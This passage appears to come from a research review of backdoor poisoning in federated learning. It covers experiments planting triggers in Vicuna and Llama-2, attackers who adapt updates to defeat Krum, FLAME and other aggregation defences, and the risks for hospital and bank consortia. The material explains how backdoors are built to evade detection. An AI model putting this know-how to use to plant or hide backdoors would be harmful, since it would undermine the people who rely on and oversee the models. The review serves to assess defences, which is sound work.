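The main experiments used ten clients with similar data, two language models (Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B) and 100 rounds of training. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string of letters. The ASR depended on both the amount of poison and how many clients held it:

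| Clients with poisoned data | Share of their data poisoned | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10% | 93% to almost 100% |
| All ten | 2% | Above 70% |
| Four | 10% | Above 60% |
| One | 10% | Below 1% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the amount of poisoned data increased. The poisoned share in the top row is close to the 9% calculated above for the experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the similarity shows why a finding that data poisoning leaves accuracy intact does not rule out backdoors.

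In the bottom row, only one of the ten clients unwittingly trained on poisoned data, and the other nine diluted the effect almost completely. A malicious member could have a larger effect, because it could poison a larger share of its data or enlarge its update.

The paper's results are more favourable to existing defences than its abstract, which calls them fundamentally ineffective against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for poisoned updates by analysing their frequency components, kept the ASR close to 0 as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. They lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points on average. With FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median, the ASR still rose with the number of affected clients. All three defences failed when most clients were affected.

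These defences therefore need most clients to have clean data, not just honest intentions. Ten reputable hospitals could fail to meet this requirement if six of them used the same contaminated public dataset or the same careless labelling company. The server's own reference data would not help if they came from the same source. Before training begins, members can reduce the risk by comparing lists of the outside data they use.

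### Three federations in practice

The Cancer AI Alliance links cancer centres in the United States. Fred Hutch (2026), a member, reports that the alliance is testing eight projects on de-identified clinical data from four institutions. Each centre trains on its own premises and connects to a central orchestration component, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research*. Dana-Farber, another member, describes a unified technical, legal and governance structure, which is consistent with the assumption that contracts bind the members. But with only four participants, there would be no clean majority if two centres used the same contaminated data.

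McWeeney reports that the NCI network's first-year prototype used NVIDIA FLARE, which is open-source software. Two of McWeeney's co-authors work for NVIDIA. FLARE gives each user a role with limited permissions, and each site can set its own access rules. NCI is also developing standard model descriptions that include the privacy and security protocols members follow.

McWeeney proposes that medical centres match their controls to the risk of each project. Low-risk projects would get a quick review and standard access controls. If both the data and the model are high-risk, as with a language model that uses patient records to support clinical decisions, reviewers would also assess the model's resistance to attack, and the centres would vet the main administrators. Reviewers could, for example, test resistance by simulating attacks on the training pipeline before real training starts.

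These high-risk projects would also have to use homomorphic encryption, differential privacy (which adds noise to protect individual records), or both. With homomorphic encryption, the server adds up encrypted updates without decrypting them. In NVIDIA's benchmark, this made training 20% slower and messages 15 times as large. The encryption protects patients from an insider at the server, but it prevents the server from running an ordinary backdoor filter. A centre that follows this advice could therefore be unable to inspect updates in the projects where a backdoor would do the most harm.

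The third federation belongs to Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a plan for 12 financial institutions to train a fraud detector together. Swift would manage the central server, which would run in a trusted execution environment and use secure aggregation. Rhino Health would supply the platform, and Capgemini would integrate it.

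Swift (2025) later reported on experiments with 13 institutions. The shared model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. Swift is owned by its members, which makes it a more neutral operator than one of the competing banks would be. However, neither account mentions a check for poisoned updates. With secure aggregation, Swift could run the server faithfully and still be unable to tell which bank had planted a backdoor.

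## What may the attacker know about the defence?

An attacker inside a hospital or bank controls that member's updates but still has to get them past the server's defence, which is easier if the attacker knows how the server filters updates. Published threat models differ widely on how much the attacker knows. Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule, its settings and every honest update of the current round.

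Suppose ten hospitals use Krum, the rule that keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and set it to allow for three malicious members. From weak to strong, an attacker at one hospital might know the following:

| Level | In this example | How the hospital could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rule | A server combines the updates somehow | It needs no source |
| The rule | The server uses Krum | The members' agreement, open-source software, or probing |
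| The rule and its parameters | Krum, set for three malicious members | A shared configuration file, or an employee of the operator |
| The rule, its parameters and the current honest updates | All of this, plus the other nine updates before it sends its own | A live leak |

An attacker could see the updates without knowing the aggregation rule. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) therefore treats knowledge of the two separately and considers four attackers, who know both, only the rule, only the updates, or neither.

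Researchers often say they tested a defence against an "adaptive" attacker, but they define the term differently. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023), it means an attacker who can observe the defence and adjust to it. Fenaux and colleagues' definition also includes knowledge of the honest updates. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the lack of an accepted definition makes it harder to assess how well defences detect attacks. Readers can learn little from a claim of robustness to adaptive attackers unless it specifies what those attackers knew.

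### Knowing the defence, the model and the data

An attacker can know the defence, the global model or other clients' data without knowing the other two. An employee who runs a hospital's training code sees the global model in every round but may not know how the server filters updates. A company that sells labelled images to the hospital never sees the model but may have read a paper in which the consortium describes its defence.

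Papers use "white-box" for different kinds of attacker knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues call an attacker "whitebox" if they know the parameters and outputs of the current global model. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) calls its setting white-box because every participant knows the model's architecture and the clients' training settings. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (2023), which proposes a defence against model poisoning, uses the term for an attacker who knows the honest clients' gradients, and "pure white-box" for one who knows that the defence exists and how it works.

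Papers use "full knowledge" to mean different things. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes untargeted attacks by Fang and colleagues in which it means access to all honest clients' updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues use it to mean access to all clients' data. Data reveal more than updates, because an attacker with a hospital's records and the current model can compute roughly what update the hospital will send.

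A consortium member receives the current global model in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that when the clients are phones, an attacker would have to break into a great many of them to see the model in most rounds. They also assume that the model used for predictions is different from the one in training, so an outsider cannot learn about the model in training by querying the one in use.

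### How members could learn the rule

Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see how the server aggregates updates or whether it runs a defence, but they allow that an attacker may find ways to probe the server. 3DFed, for example, is an attack that uses feedback from the previous round, which it gets from the global model. If the new model shows no trace of a member's update, the member can infer that the server rejected it. A consortium member can repeat this check every round.

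Dao and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation algorithm. But they chose the defences in their benchmark partly because open-source implementations exist. An attacker who does not know which of the 17 defences a consortium uses could download them and look for an attack that works against most.

In practice, the members may know the server's defence rule. A children's hospital, for example, would want to know before joining whether the server is likely to discard its updates, so the members might write the rule into their agreement. They might also all install the same open-source software, whose code includes the defence.

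A consortium that wants to verify its server will also find it hard to keep the defence secret from an attacker among its members. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* notes that clients who expect a defence cannot be sure that the server runs it faithfully, and proposes verification with zero-knowledge proofs. A member normally has to know what the defence is to understand a proof that the server applied it. Members also need to know the defence in CrowdGuard, because they approve the code that the enclaves run.

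### Settings, thresholds and secrets

Some parameters are fixed settings, such as the number of malicious clients that Krum allows for. A norm limit is particularly hard to hide. With norm proofs, each client has to show that its update is within the limit, so the operator must tell every client the limit.

Wen and colleagues study an attacker at this level. The server averages the updates under a norm limit, and the attacker makes full use of the limit. The attacker also knows how many training steps the other clients take and at what learning rate, but has only one client's data. It simulates the other clients' training over the current round and several later ones, using random batches of its own clean data. It then optimises its update so that the backdoor survives this simulated training. In one experiment, the backdoor still worked about 60% of the time at the end of training, compared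 with 20% for an attack that ignored the other clients.

In a consortium, the quality of such a simulation depends on which member the attacker has compromised. A general hospital's records may be a fair substitute for those of other general hospitals, but a children's hospital's records would poorly predict the updates a cardiac clinic will send.

Other thresholds change from round to round. TAG's threshold is 2 times the trusted model's distance, which the server computes on its own clean data, so an attacker who knows the factor still doesn't know the threshold. Suppose the true distance is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.20. If the attacker trained a clean model on its own hospital's data and measured a distance of 0.13, it would expect a threshold of 0.26. A malicious model at 0.24 would then fail because it exceeds the real threshold.

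Fenaux and colleagues propose this kind of substitution against MASA. In MASA, the server uses a private dataset to try to make each client's model forget its task, and observes how the model behaves. Their attacker uses its own benign data in place of the server's dataset. They designed this attack but did not test it, so it's unclear how similar the attacker's data would have to be to the server's for the attack to work.

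### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy has the whole system except the key. Many people have to know a system's design, and its owners cannot replace it quickly if one of those people reveals it. A key is short, few people need it, and its users can change it at once.

The reasoning applies well to a consortium. Ten institutions have administrators, lawyers, contractors and former employees who may know which defence the server runs, and the attacker may be one of them. If the defence depended on secrecy, the members could not tell when it had stopped working or ask outside experts to look for weaknesses in it.

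Many defences have no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean are fixed calculations on the updates, so an attacker who knows the rule and its settings has only the honest members' updates left to discover.

Defences that use random inputs or private data have something closer to a secret key. XMAM, for example, compares the clients' models on an arbitrary matrix. If the server draws a new random matrix after all the updates have arrived, an attacker cannot prepare for that particular matrix but might still train a model that looks normal on most matrices. FLTrust's root dataset is a weaker secret because the server reuses it every round and an attacker's own clean data may resemble it.

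Experiments with untargeted attacks give some evidence of how much protection a secret aggregation rule provides. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, the attacks by Fang and colleagues have no noticeable effect unless the attacker knows the rule. But secrecy made almost no difference to better attacks in one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's CIFAR-10 experiments. The attacker saw no honest updates, and an attack tailored to the rule reduced accuracy by 45.6%, while one designed without knowing the rule reduced it by 44.5%.

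### The case against worst-case assumptions

Shejwalkar and colleagues object that research on poisoning is mostly worst-case analysis, and that its conclusions do not apply to systems in use. A defence can fail against an attacker who knows everything and still be adequate against any attacker the members are likely to face. Members who reject such a defence may adopt an aggregation rule that does more damage than the attack would have done.

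Defences with stronger theoretical guarantees can reduce accuracy considerably. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and 1,000 clients, many more than a consortium has. Plain averaging and norm bounding both gave an accuracy of 86.6%, while Krum gave 46.9% and CRFL, a defence with a certified guarantee, gave 64.1%.

This objection does not support keeping the rule secret, however. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that even the attackers they consider realistic know the server's aggregation rule. They reject as impractical the assumption that an attacker can access all the clients' data. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* similarly calls access to all honest updates "a strong and impractical assumption". The critics of worst-case analysis thus agree with Fenaux and colleagues that the attacker may know the rule, but disagree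 with them about what the attacker can see of the other clients.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports the assumption that an attacker knows the defence's rule and its fixed settings, and a consortium has good reason to adopt that assumption as its minimum. The principle does not extend to the honest updates, because they are not part of the defence's design, so assuming that the attacker also sees them requires a separate argument.

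Fenaux and colleagues borrow an argument from cryptography for assuming an almost all-knowing attacker. A defence that withstands this attacker will withstand every weaker one, because a weaker attacker can do nothing that the stronger one could not. A consortium using such a defence would not have to guess what its attackers know.

If a defence withstands every attack by someone who sees all the honest updates, it also withstands an otherwise identical attacker who has to guess them. An experiment tries only a few attacks, so how well it supports this conclusion depends on how strong they are. If the attacker who sees the updates defeats Krum, the one who has to guess them may or may not succeed. Such a result shows that Krum has no worst-case security, but not that it would fail in a particular consortium.

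### The full-information attacker

Fenaux and colleagues call theirs the full-information adaptive adversary. It controls $m$ colluding clients out of $n$, always fewer than half. In every round it knows the aggregation rule, the rule's parameters and the updates of all honest clients before it submits its own. It can therefore choose its updates as a function of all of these:

$$(\Delta_1^t,\dots,\Delta_m^t) = A\big(\text{rule},\ \text{parameters},\ \theta^t,\ \Delta_{m+1}^t,\dots,\Delta_n^t\big)$$

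Here clients 1 to $m$ are malicious and the rest are honest. Without a leak, an attacker has to estimate the honest updates $\Delta_{m+1}^t,\dots,\Delta_n^t$ from its own data and earlier global models.

The definition of "full information" leaves open whether the attacker knows any private data on the server or the random choices used in some aggregation rules. Median-of-means, for example, assigns clients to random groups, averages the updates in each group and takes the median of the averages. An attacker who knows the rule and every honest update may still not know which clients will be in its group. Studies that use this attacker should therefore specify whether it knows the server's reference data and random draws.

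With Krum there are no such unknowns, and the earlier example of five hospitals shows how knowing the honest updates helps an attacker. The honest updates were 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0. The malicious hospital sent 2.0, but Krum selected 1.2. If the malicious hospital had seen the other four updates, it could have calculated that an update just below 1.6 would win. An update of 1.59 scores about 0.152, compared with 0.160 for the best honest update, so Krum would have moved the global model by 1.59 instead of 1.2.

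Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had earlier defined a similar attacker for untargeted poisoning, who knows both the aggregation rule and the honest updates. They concede that this attacker has "limited practical significance", but keep it because earlier studies had used it to judge how severe poisoning could be, and because it lets the operator of a server test its own rule. The operator already receives every update, so it can simulate the attacker on a copy of the round without leaking anything.

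They also include an attacker who sees the honest updates but doesn't know the rule, to find the upper limit of what an attack can do without that knowledge. They model the attacker who knows only the rule by computing honest-looking updates from the malicious clients' clean data, much as Wen and colleagues do.

### Is this attacker compatible with a trusted server?

Fenaux and colleagues do not explain how the attacker would get the honest updates. If the server waits for every member before it aggregates, a malicious member can submit last, so timing need not be an obstacle. But it would also have to read the other updates, which exist only on the server, on the network and at the other clients.

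If the operator passes the updates on, the server is no longer keeping them confidential as members expect, though it may still run the defence correctly. An intruder could also copy the updates from an honest operator, but would have to do so in every round, before aggregation. An intruder with that access might well be able to switch the defence off, in which case the server could no longer be treated as trusted.

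Ordinary encryption should stop an attacker from reading the honest members' updates on the network. To get them from the other clients instead, the attacker would need access that lets it read every honest member's updates but not change them. A supplier whose monitoring software collects logs from every hospital might have such access. If the supplier could also alter the updates, the attacker would control all the members and the assumption of an honest majority would fail.

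A full-information attacker can exist even when the server executes the defence correctly, but only if the attacker can read much more than it can change. This could plausibly happen when one bank runs the server for a consortium of banks. An employee of that bank might control its client and be allowed to watch incoming updates to diagnose faults, but have no permission to alter the server's software. The contract may describe the server as trusted even though nobody considered this employee. A threat model for a consortium should record who can read the updates and whether they can do so before the round closes.

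Some designs rule out this route. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the operator's staff. In CrowdGuard, a member that broke into its own enclave could read the other models only after every member had submitted its model, too late to adapt its own update for that round.

### What a member learns without any leak

Every member receives the global model before and after each round and knows its own update. Under plain averaging, client $k$ can use this to work out the combined contribution of all the others:

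$$\sum_{j\neq k} p_j\,\Delta_j^t = \frac{\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t}{\eta} - p_k\,\Delta_k^t$$

The client needs to know its weight $p_k$ and the server's learning rate $\eta$, which are often part of the shared configuration.

In an example with two equally weighted hospitals, a learning rate of 1 and a one-parameter model, hospital A sends an update of +0.2 and the parameter moves from 2.0 to 2.3. The average of the two updates is 0.3, so their sum is 0.6 and hospital B must have sent +0.4. The same calculation works for every parameter of a real model, so A recovers B's entire update exactly. Even under secure aggregation, A can then try to reconstruct B's patient records from that update.

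Now suppose there are 20 hospitals. A again sends +0.2, and the parameter moves from 2.0 to 2.03. The 20 updates therefore sum to 0.6, and the other 19 sum to 0.4. A cannot tell whether each of them sent about 0.02, or whether ten sent +0.4 and nine sent −0.4. It knows their average but not their spread, which it would need to judge whether its own update looks unusual.

Robust aggregation rules differ in how much they reveal about members' updates. When Krum chooses a single update and the learning rate is 1, the change in the global model is exactly that update. Every member then sees one institution's complete update in each round, but not which institution sent it. In a federation of 20, this exposes the chosen member much more than averaging would.

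The attacker gets all of this information after the round. The delay makes no difference to privacy, since a hospital's update reveals just as much a day later. It can matter a great deal for an attack on the model, because the server has already combined the attacker's update with the rest. The attacker can use what it has learned only in a later round, when the honest members will send different updates.

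*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) acknowledges that it may seem too strong to assume an attacker can see every client's updates, but notes that updates change less from round to round as the model converges. A malicious client can then estimate the other clients' combined contribution fairly well from the previous global model.

Under plain averaging, such an estimate is almost as useful to the attacker as a leak of the honest updates. Suppose the attacker at one of the 20 hospitals wants to raise the parameter by exactly 0.5, so the 20 updates must add up to 10. The other 19 added up to 0.40 in the previous round, so the attacker sends 9.60. This time they add up to 0.36, and the parameter rises by 0.498. If the attacker had seen the honest updates live, it would have sent 9.64 and raised the parameter by the full 0.5.

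Under Krum, the same attacker would be much worse off without the leak. The sum of the others' updates would not help, because Krum's scores depend on the distances between individual updates, and the attacker would see only the winning update from the previous round. In the federation of five hospitals, the malicious member would see that the model had moved by 1.2, but not that the other honest updates were 1.0, 1.6 and 4.0. It therefore could not work out that 1.59 would have won, and the limit would be different in the next round.

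## How do defences fare against an attacker who knows them?

Most defences fail against such an attacker when used alone. Fenaux and colleagues tested them against the full-information attacker, who knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. In federations of 20 clients, one to four malicious clients were enough to defeat each of six well-known defences. One combination, Krum followed by fine-tuning on clean data, withstood every attack they tried. However, the resulting models were less accurate, and a defence could pass the test while the backdoor still worked on a third of its inputs.

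### Norm bounding and median-of-means

Norm bounding shortens every update that exceeds a length limit, so it works well against model replacement. But it ignores an update's direction, so an attacker who knows the rule can send a backdoored update within the limit, and it will pass unchanged.

With eight malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded at every limit that Fenaux and colleagues tried. Smaller limits delayed it, but they also shortened the honest updates and lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

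Median-of-means takes the median of group averages, separately for every parameter. Suppose six hospitals form three random pairs and send these invented values for one parameter:

| Pair | Updates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 and 9.1 (malicious) | 4.6 |

The median of the pair averages is 0.3, while a plain average of all six updates would be 1.7. If a hospital in pair 2 were also malicious and sent 9.4 instead of 0.4, that pair's average would be 4.8 and the median would rise to 4.6.

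If the single attacker had honestly sent 0.1, the median would have been 0.2, so even one attacker moved the result by 0.1. An informed attacker exploits the way small shifts like this add up over all the parameters of a model. In a network with ten million parameters, a shift of 0.001 in each one moves the model by a distance of about 3.2.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested a variant, robust median-of-means, which repeats the random grouping ten times and averages the medians. It gave almost no extra protection.

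### Multi-Metrics

Multi-Metrics looks for unusual updates using three measures together: Euclidean length, Manhattan length (the sum of the absolute values), and the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, argue that any single measure misses some attacks. For example, the updates (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a Euclidean length of 2, but their Manhattan lengths are 2 and 4.

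For each measure, the server adds up how far a client's value lies from every other client's value. If four clients have Euclidean lengths of 2, 2, 3 and 7, the last one gets 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 and each of the first two gets 0 + 1 + 5 = 6. The server then combines a client's three sums, $x_k$, into one score:

$$d_k = \sqrt{x_k^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} x_k}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sums, which describes how much the sums vary between clients and how strongly the measures are correlated. Its inverse puts the measures on a common scale and keeps two similar measures from counting twice. The server discards the highest-scoring clients, a fixed share of the total, and averages the rest.

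The calculation needs more than three clients, so the smallest medical federations cannot use it. The share is also fixed, so a server that keeps 70% of ten hospitals discards three in every round, even when all ten are honest. A specialist hospital is likely to be among the three.

Huang and colleagues tested Multi-Metrics on CIFAR-10 against an attack that mislabels rare kinds of image and keeps the malicious model close to the global one. The attack success rate (ASR) was 55% under plain averaging and 3% under Multi-Metrics, with almost no loss of accuracy. Multi-Metrics combines three measures, and none of them brought the ASR below 54% when the server used it alone. On loan records split by US state, the defence reduced the ASR from 61% to 0% and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

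The Multi-Metrics threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but the main experiments use attacks that other researchers designed before Multi-Metrics existed. Multi-Metrics scores each update on three measures, which describe very little of an update with millions of parameters. An attacker who knows the defence can exploit this, because a backdoored update that looks typical on all three measures passes.

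### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine three steps. In each round, the server does the following:

1. **Clustering.** It measures the angle between every pair of client models and looks for one dense group that contains more than half of them. It drops every model outside the group.
2. **Clipping.** It takes the median distance of all the client models from the global model, and shortens any longer update to that distance.
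3. **Noise.** It averages the remaining models and adds random noise to every parameter, with a standard deviation proportional to the median distance.

The clustering step avoids a weakness of earlier methods that split the models into two clusters and drop the smaller one. If attackers plant two different backdoors at once, there are three kinds of model but only two clusters, so models with one of the backdoors may be grouped with the honest models. A two-way split may also discard many honest models when nobody is attacking.

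The clipping limit uses the median because most clients are honest, which ensures that the median lies within the range of honest values. For example, if five hospitals' models are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 6.0, the limit is 1.4. If the model at 6.0 got through the clustering step, the server would cut its update to 23% of its original length.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and controls fewer than half of the clients. They accept that such an attacker can make a malicious model arbitrarily hard to detect, because it controls both the angle and the length of its update. The clustering step is therefore meant to catch only the most damaging models, and the added noise has to neutralise the rest. They prove that enough noise does this for linear models, but rely on experiments for neural networks.

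An attacker who knows FLAME's steps can aim for a backdoored update with an ordinary direction and length. Only the added noise would then counter the backdoor, and that noise has to stay weak enough for the model to work. Fenaux and colleagues add that noise is effective only when there are few malicious clients, and they cite an earlier study in which nine malicious clients out of 20 defeated FLAME.

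Other tests of FLAME disagree widely. *FedBAP* reports that three published attacks, including the simple *BadNets* trigger, reached average ASRs of 96% to 100% against FLAME. Huang and colleagues measured an ASR below 1% for two other attacks on CIFAR-10. Both papers propose rival defences, so neither team had a reason to favour FLAME.

### Clipped super-fine-tuning

After federated training ends, the server can fine-tune the global model on its own clean data to try to remove the backdoor. Super-fine-tuning, a method for centrally trained models, repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during this process. The high rates help overwrite what the model has learned, and the low rates let it converge again.

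When Fenaux and colleagues applied this method to federated models, accuracy collapsed and the backdoor remained. They therefore limited the length of the gradient in each training step. With a limit of 2, a gradient of length 40 is scaled down to a twentieth of its size. They call this method clipped super-fine-tuning. It clips gradients in the server's own training, whereas norm bounding clips the clients' updates.

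An informed attacker exploits the absence of the trigger from clean data. Training on clean data does not directly counter the backdoor, so the backdoor survives if the model has learned it firmly enough.

### How many malicious clients it took

Fenaux and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 20 clients, which jointly trained a ResNet-18 image classifier. All the clients took part in every round, and one, two, four or eight of them were malicious. The researchers stopped at eight because Krum's guarantee does not extend to nine. The trigger was either a small pattern stamped on the image or one blended into it, and an attack counted as successful if its ASR was above 50%.

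The first version of the study gives these averages over three runs for the stamped trigger, at the smallest number of malicious clients that succeeded:

| Defence | Malicious clients out of 20 | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 96.9% | 80.2% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Clipped super-fine-tuning, 2,000 clean images | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% |

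A revised version adds FLAME, which two malicious clients defeated, and Multi-Metrics, which took four to defeat. It designs attacks on 13 defences but tests them on only seven. For the other six, including MASA, the designs are plausible arguments, rather than experimental evidence, that the defence is vulnerable.

An operator who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the attack, and with Krum would have preferred the backdoored model. Krum reached only about 70% accuracy when it rejected simpler attacks with the same triggers, which is lower than when it selected the adaptive attacker's update. That update carried over much of what the honest updates had in common, whereas a single honest update contributes only what one client has learned.

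The result for fine-tuning is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The runs in the table used a gradient limit of 2, but in a separate test with one malicious client, limits of 5 and 10 removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning also removed the blended trigger when there was only one attacker. With eight attackers, none of the limits Fenaux and colleagues tried removed the stamped trigger.

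The attack on Krum would be harder if nobody could see the honest updates before the round closes, since it uses those updates to judge what Krum will accept. But Fenaux and colleagues point out that their attacks on norm bounding and median-of-means do not need the honest updates, so an attacker who knows only the rule and its settings can carry out both.

### What Fang and Chen found in 2023

An earlier study, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023), found that well-regarded defences fail against an attack designed with them in mind. It tested seven defences with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on non-IID data. The attack changes only a small share of the model's parameters, those that matter least for ordinary inputs, and adapts the trigger to the model. The attacker relies on its own data and the global models it receives, so it is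 weaker than the one in *Hammer and Anvil*.

Three of the defences are meant to clean the global model. FedDF and FedRAD train it to imitate the combined outputs of the clients' models, and FedMV Pruning removes parts that seem unimportant for clean data. The attack defeated all three, as well as robust learning rate, which reverses suspect parts of the update, and DeepSight, which clusters the clients' models.

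Bulyan, the stricter relative of Krum, did better. Fang and Chen had to adjust their attack to defeat it, and the attack then took more rounds than against other defences. They told the server to expect at most four malicious clients, the most that Bulyan can handle among 20, and varied the true number:

| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ASR |
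|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.3% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 61.2% | 25.7% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 61.0% | 80.9% | 22.7% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 56.8% | 88.9% | 19.0% | 100% |

The row with four malicious clients matters most, because there Bulyan's assumption holds and the backdoor still succeeds on both datasets.

CRFL, which clips the global model and adds noise to it, could also stop the attack in most rounds, but the noise required reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging. Fang and Chen concluded that no defence was a complete solution, and recommended Bulyan or CRFL to practitioners who could accept lower accuracy. That advice now looks optimistic for Bulyan because it builds on Krum, which a single better-informed attacker has since defeated. The attack on Krum would still need testing against Bulyan itself.

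### Why two defences might succeed where one fails

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. They define the distance in a given round as

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{malicious}}\big] \right\rVert$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update of each group and $\mathbb{E}$ the expected value. Detection and robust aggregation work best when $\delta$ is large, because honest clients are in the majority and a distant update stands out. There should therefore be some distance $\delta_1$ beyond which they always stop the backdoor. Fine-tuning works best when $\delta$ is small, because a backdoor that barely changed the model takes little retraining to remove. So there should also be a distance $\delta_2$ below which fine-tuning always removes it.

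If the server uses both defences, a backdoor can survive only at a distance between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Suppose robust aggregation stops everything beyond a distance of 5 and fine-tuning removes everything below 3. The attacker then has to stay between 3 and 5. If better fine-tuning raised the lower limit to 6, no backdoor could survive. The paper's title refers to this combination, with robust aggregation as the anvil and fine-tuning as the hammer.

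The theory also suggests why some earlier combinations of defences fell short. A method by Wu and colleagues combines pruning with fine-tuning, both of which remove weak backdoors from a finished model, but it includes nothing designed to stop an attacker who sends large updates. According to Fenaux and colleagues, FLAME has the opposite gap and leaves room for many attackers who each send a small malicious update.

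The argument does not prove that the gap closes for any real pair of defences. Fenaux and colleagues try to determine the size of the gap by experiment. The theory also describes a backdoor by a single distance within one round, although small updates can add up over many rounds.

The experiments with norm bounding suggest that a backdoor becomes harder to remove as the number of attackers grows, even when the server limits the length of every update. After fine-tuning with 2,000 clean images, the stamped trigger's attack success rate was 17% with one attacker, 40% with two, 68% with four and 84% with eight.

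### What the combinations achieved

In the first version of the study, Fenaux and colleagues added clipped super-fine-tuning to four aggregation rules. They tested each combination in eight settings: two triggers, each with one, two, four or eight malicious clients. The server had either 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the training set, or 500, which is 1%. A combination held if the final ASR was below 50%:

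| Rule before fine-tuning | Held with 2,000 images | Final accuracy | Held with 500 images | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8 of 8 | 70–76% | 8 of 8 | 57–64% |
| Norm bounding | 4 of 8 | about 84% | 6 of 8 | 68–76% |
| Median-of-means | 3 of 8 | 78–82% | 7 of 8 | 33–73% |
| Robust median-of-means | 3 of 8 | 80–83% | 7 of 8 | 36–73% |
| Plain averaging | 1 of 8 | 78–82% | 1 of 8 | 69–77% |

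Krum with fine-tuning, which the paper calls Krum⁺, is the only combination that remained effective throughout. Krum is strict because it accepts only one update per round, so a malicious update has to be close to the honest ones to be selected. Norm bounding and median-of-means let malicious clients contribute in every round, and the resulting backdoors were often too strong for fine-tuning to remove.

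In the revised version, the combinations that held had ASRs of 13.66%, 26.87% and 35.51% with eight malicious clients.

Fine-tuning removed more backdoors when it used less clean data. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the model overfits a small dataset and overwrites what it had learned before, including the backdoor. But it also loses much of what it had learned about its main task. With one attacker and the stamped trigger, median-of-means had already kept the backdoor out, with an ASR of 6% and an accuracy of 85%. Fine-tuning on 500 images then cut the accuracy to 33% and raised the ASR to 12%, which counts as one of the seven successes under the 50% criterion.

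Fenaux and colleagues repeated the test of Krum⁺ on non-IID data, giving each client a different mix of CIFAR-10 classes. The attack's ASR was between 96.76% and 99.99% before fine-tuning and below 50% afterwards for every number of attackers. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 73% to 74%. These results are encouraging for institutions whose patients differ, but the test varied only the mix of classes and used only the stamped trigger.

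On MNIST's handwritten digits, Krum⁺ reduced the ASR from almost 100% to between 9% and 24%, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. But the task is easy. A model that Fenaux and colleagues trained only on the server's 2,400 clean digits reached 94.7% accuracy, less than 3 points below the lowest accuracy with Krum⁺, so a server with that data has little need of federated learning.

### How much does it mean that Krum⁺ was undefeated?

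The 50% threshold comes from earlier work on backdoors and is lenient towards defences. With eight attackers, the stamped trigger and 2,000 clean images, Krum⁺ finished with an ASR of 36%. The same trigger's ASR was below 4% after a simpler attack that failed to implant the backdoor, so the adaptive attack had a clear effect. Against a fraud detector, a backdoor that works a third of the time may be enough for a criminal. If each payment had an independent 35.51% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 73%.

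An average ASR can also hide runs in which the backdoor survived. In a test with different amounts of clean data, the average over five runs stayed below 50% for every amount, but one run with 100 images ended at 67.7%. The results varied widely between runs even with 2,000 images.

The measured loss of accuracy depends on the baseline. Fenaux and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 2,000 images lowers accuracy by at most 4.05 points relative to the model Krum produced, which had already lost accuracy. The final Krum⁺ models were 7 to 12 points less accurate than models trained with plain averaging under attack and without fine-tuning. Norm bounding alone reached 84% to 88% accuracy in the same experiments, which gives members a strong incentive to choose it even though it is less secure.

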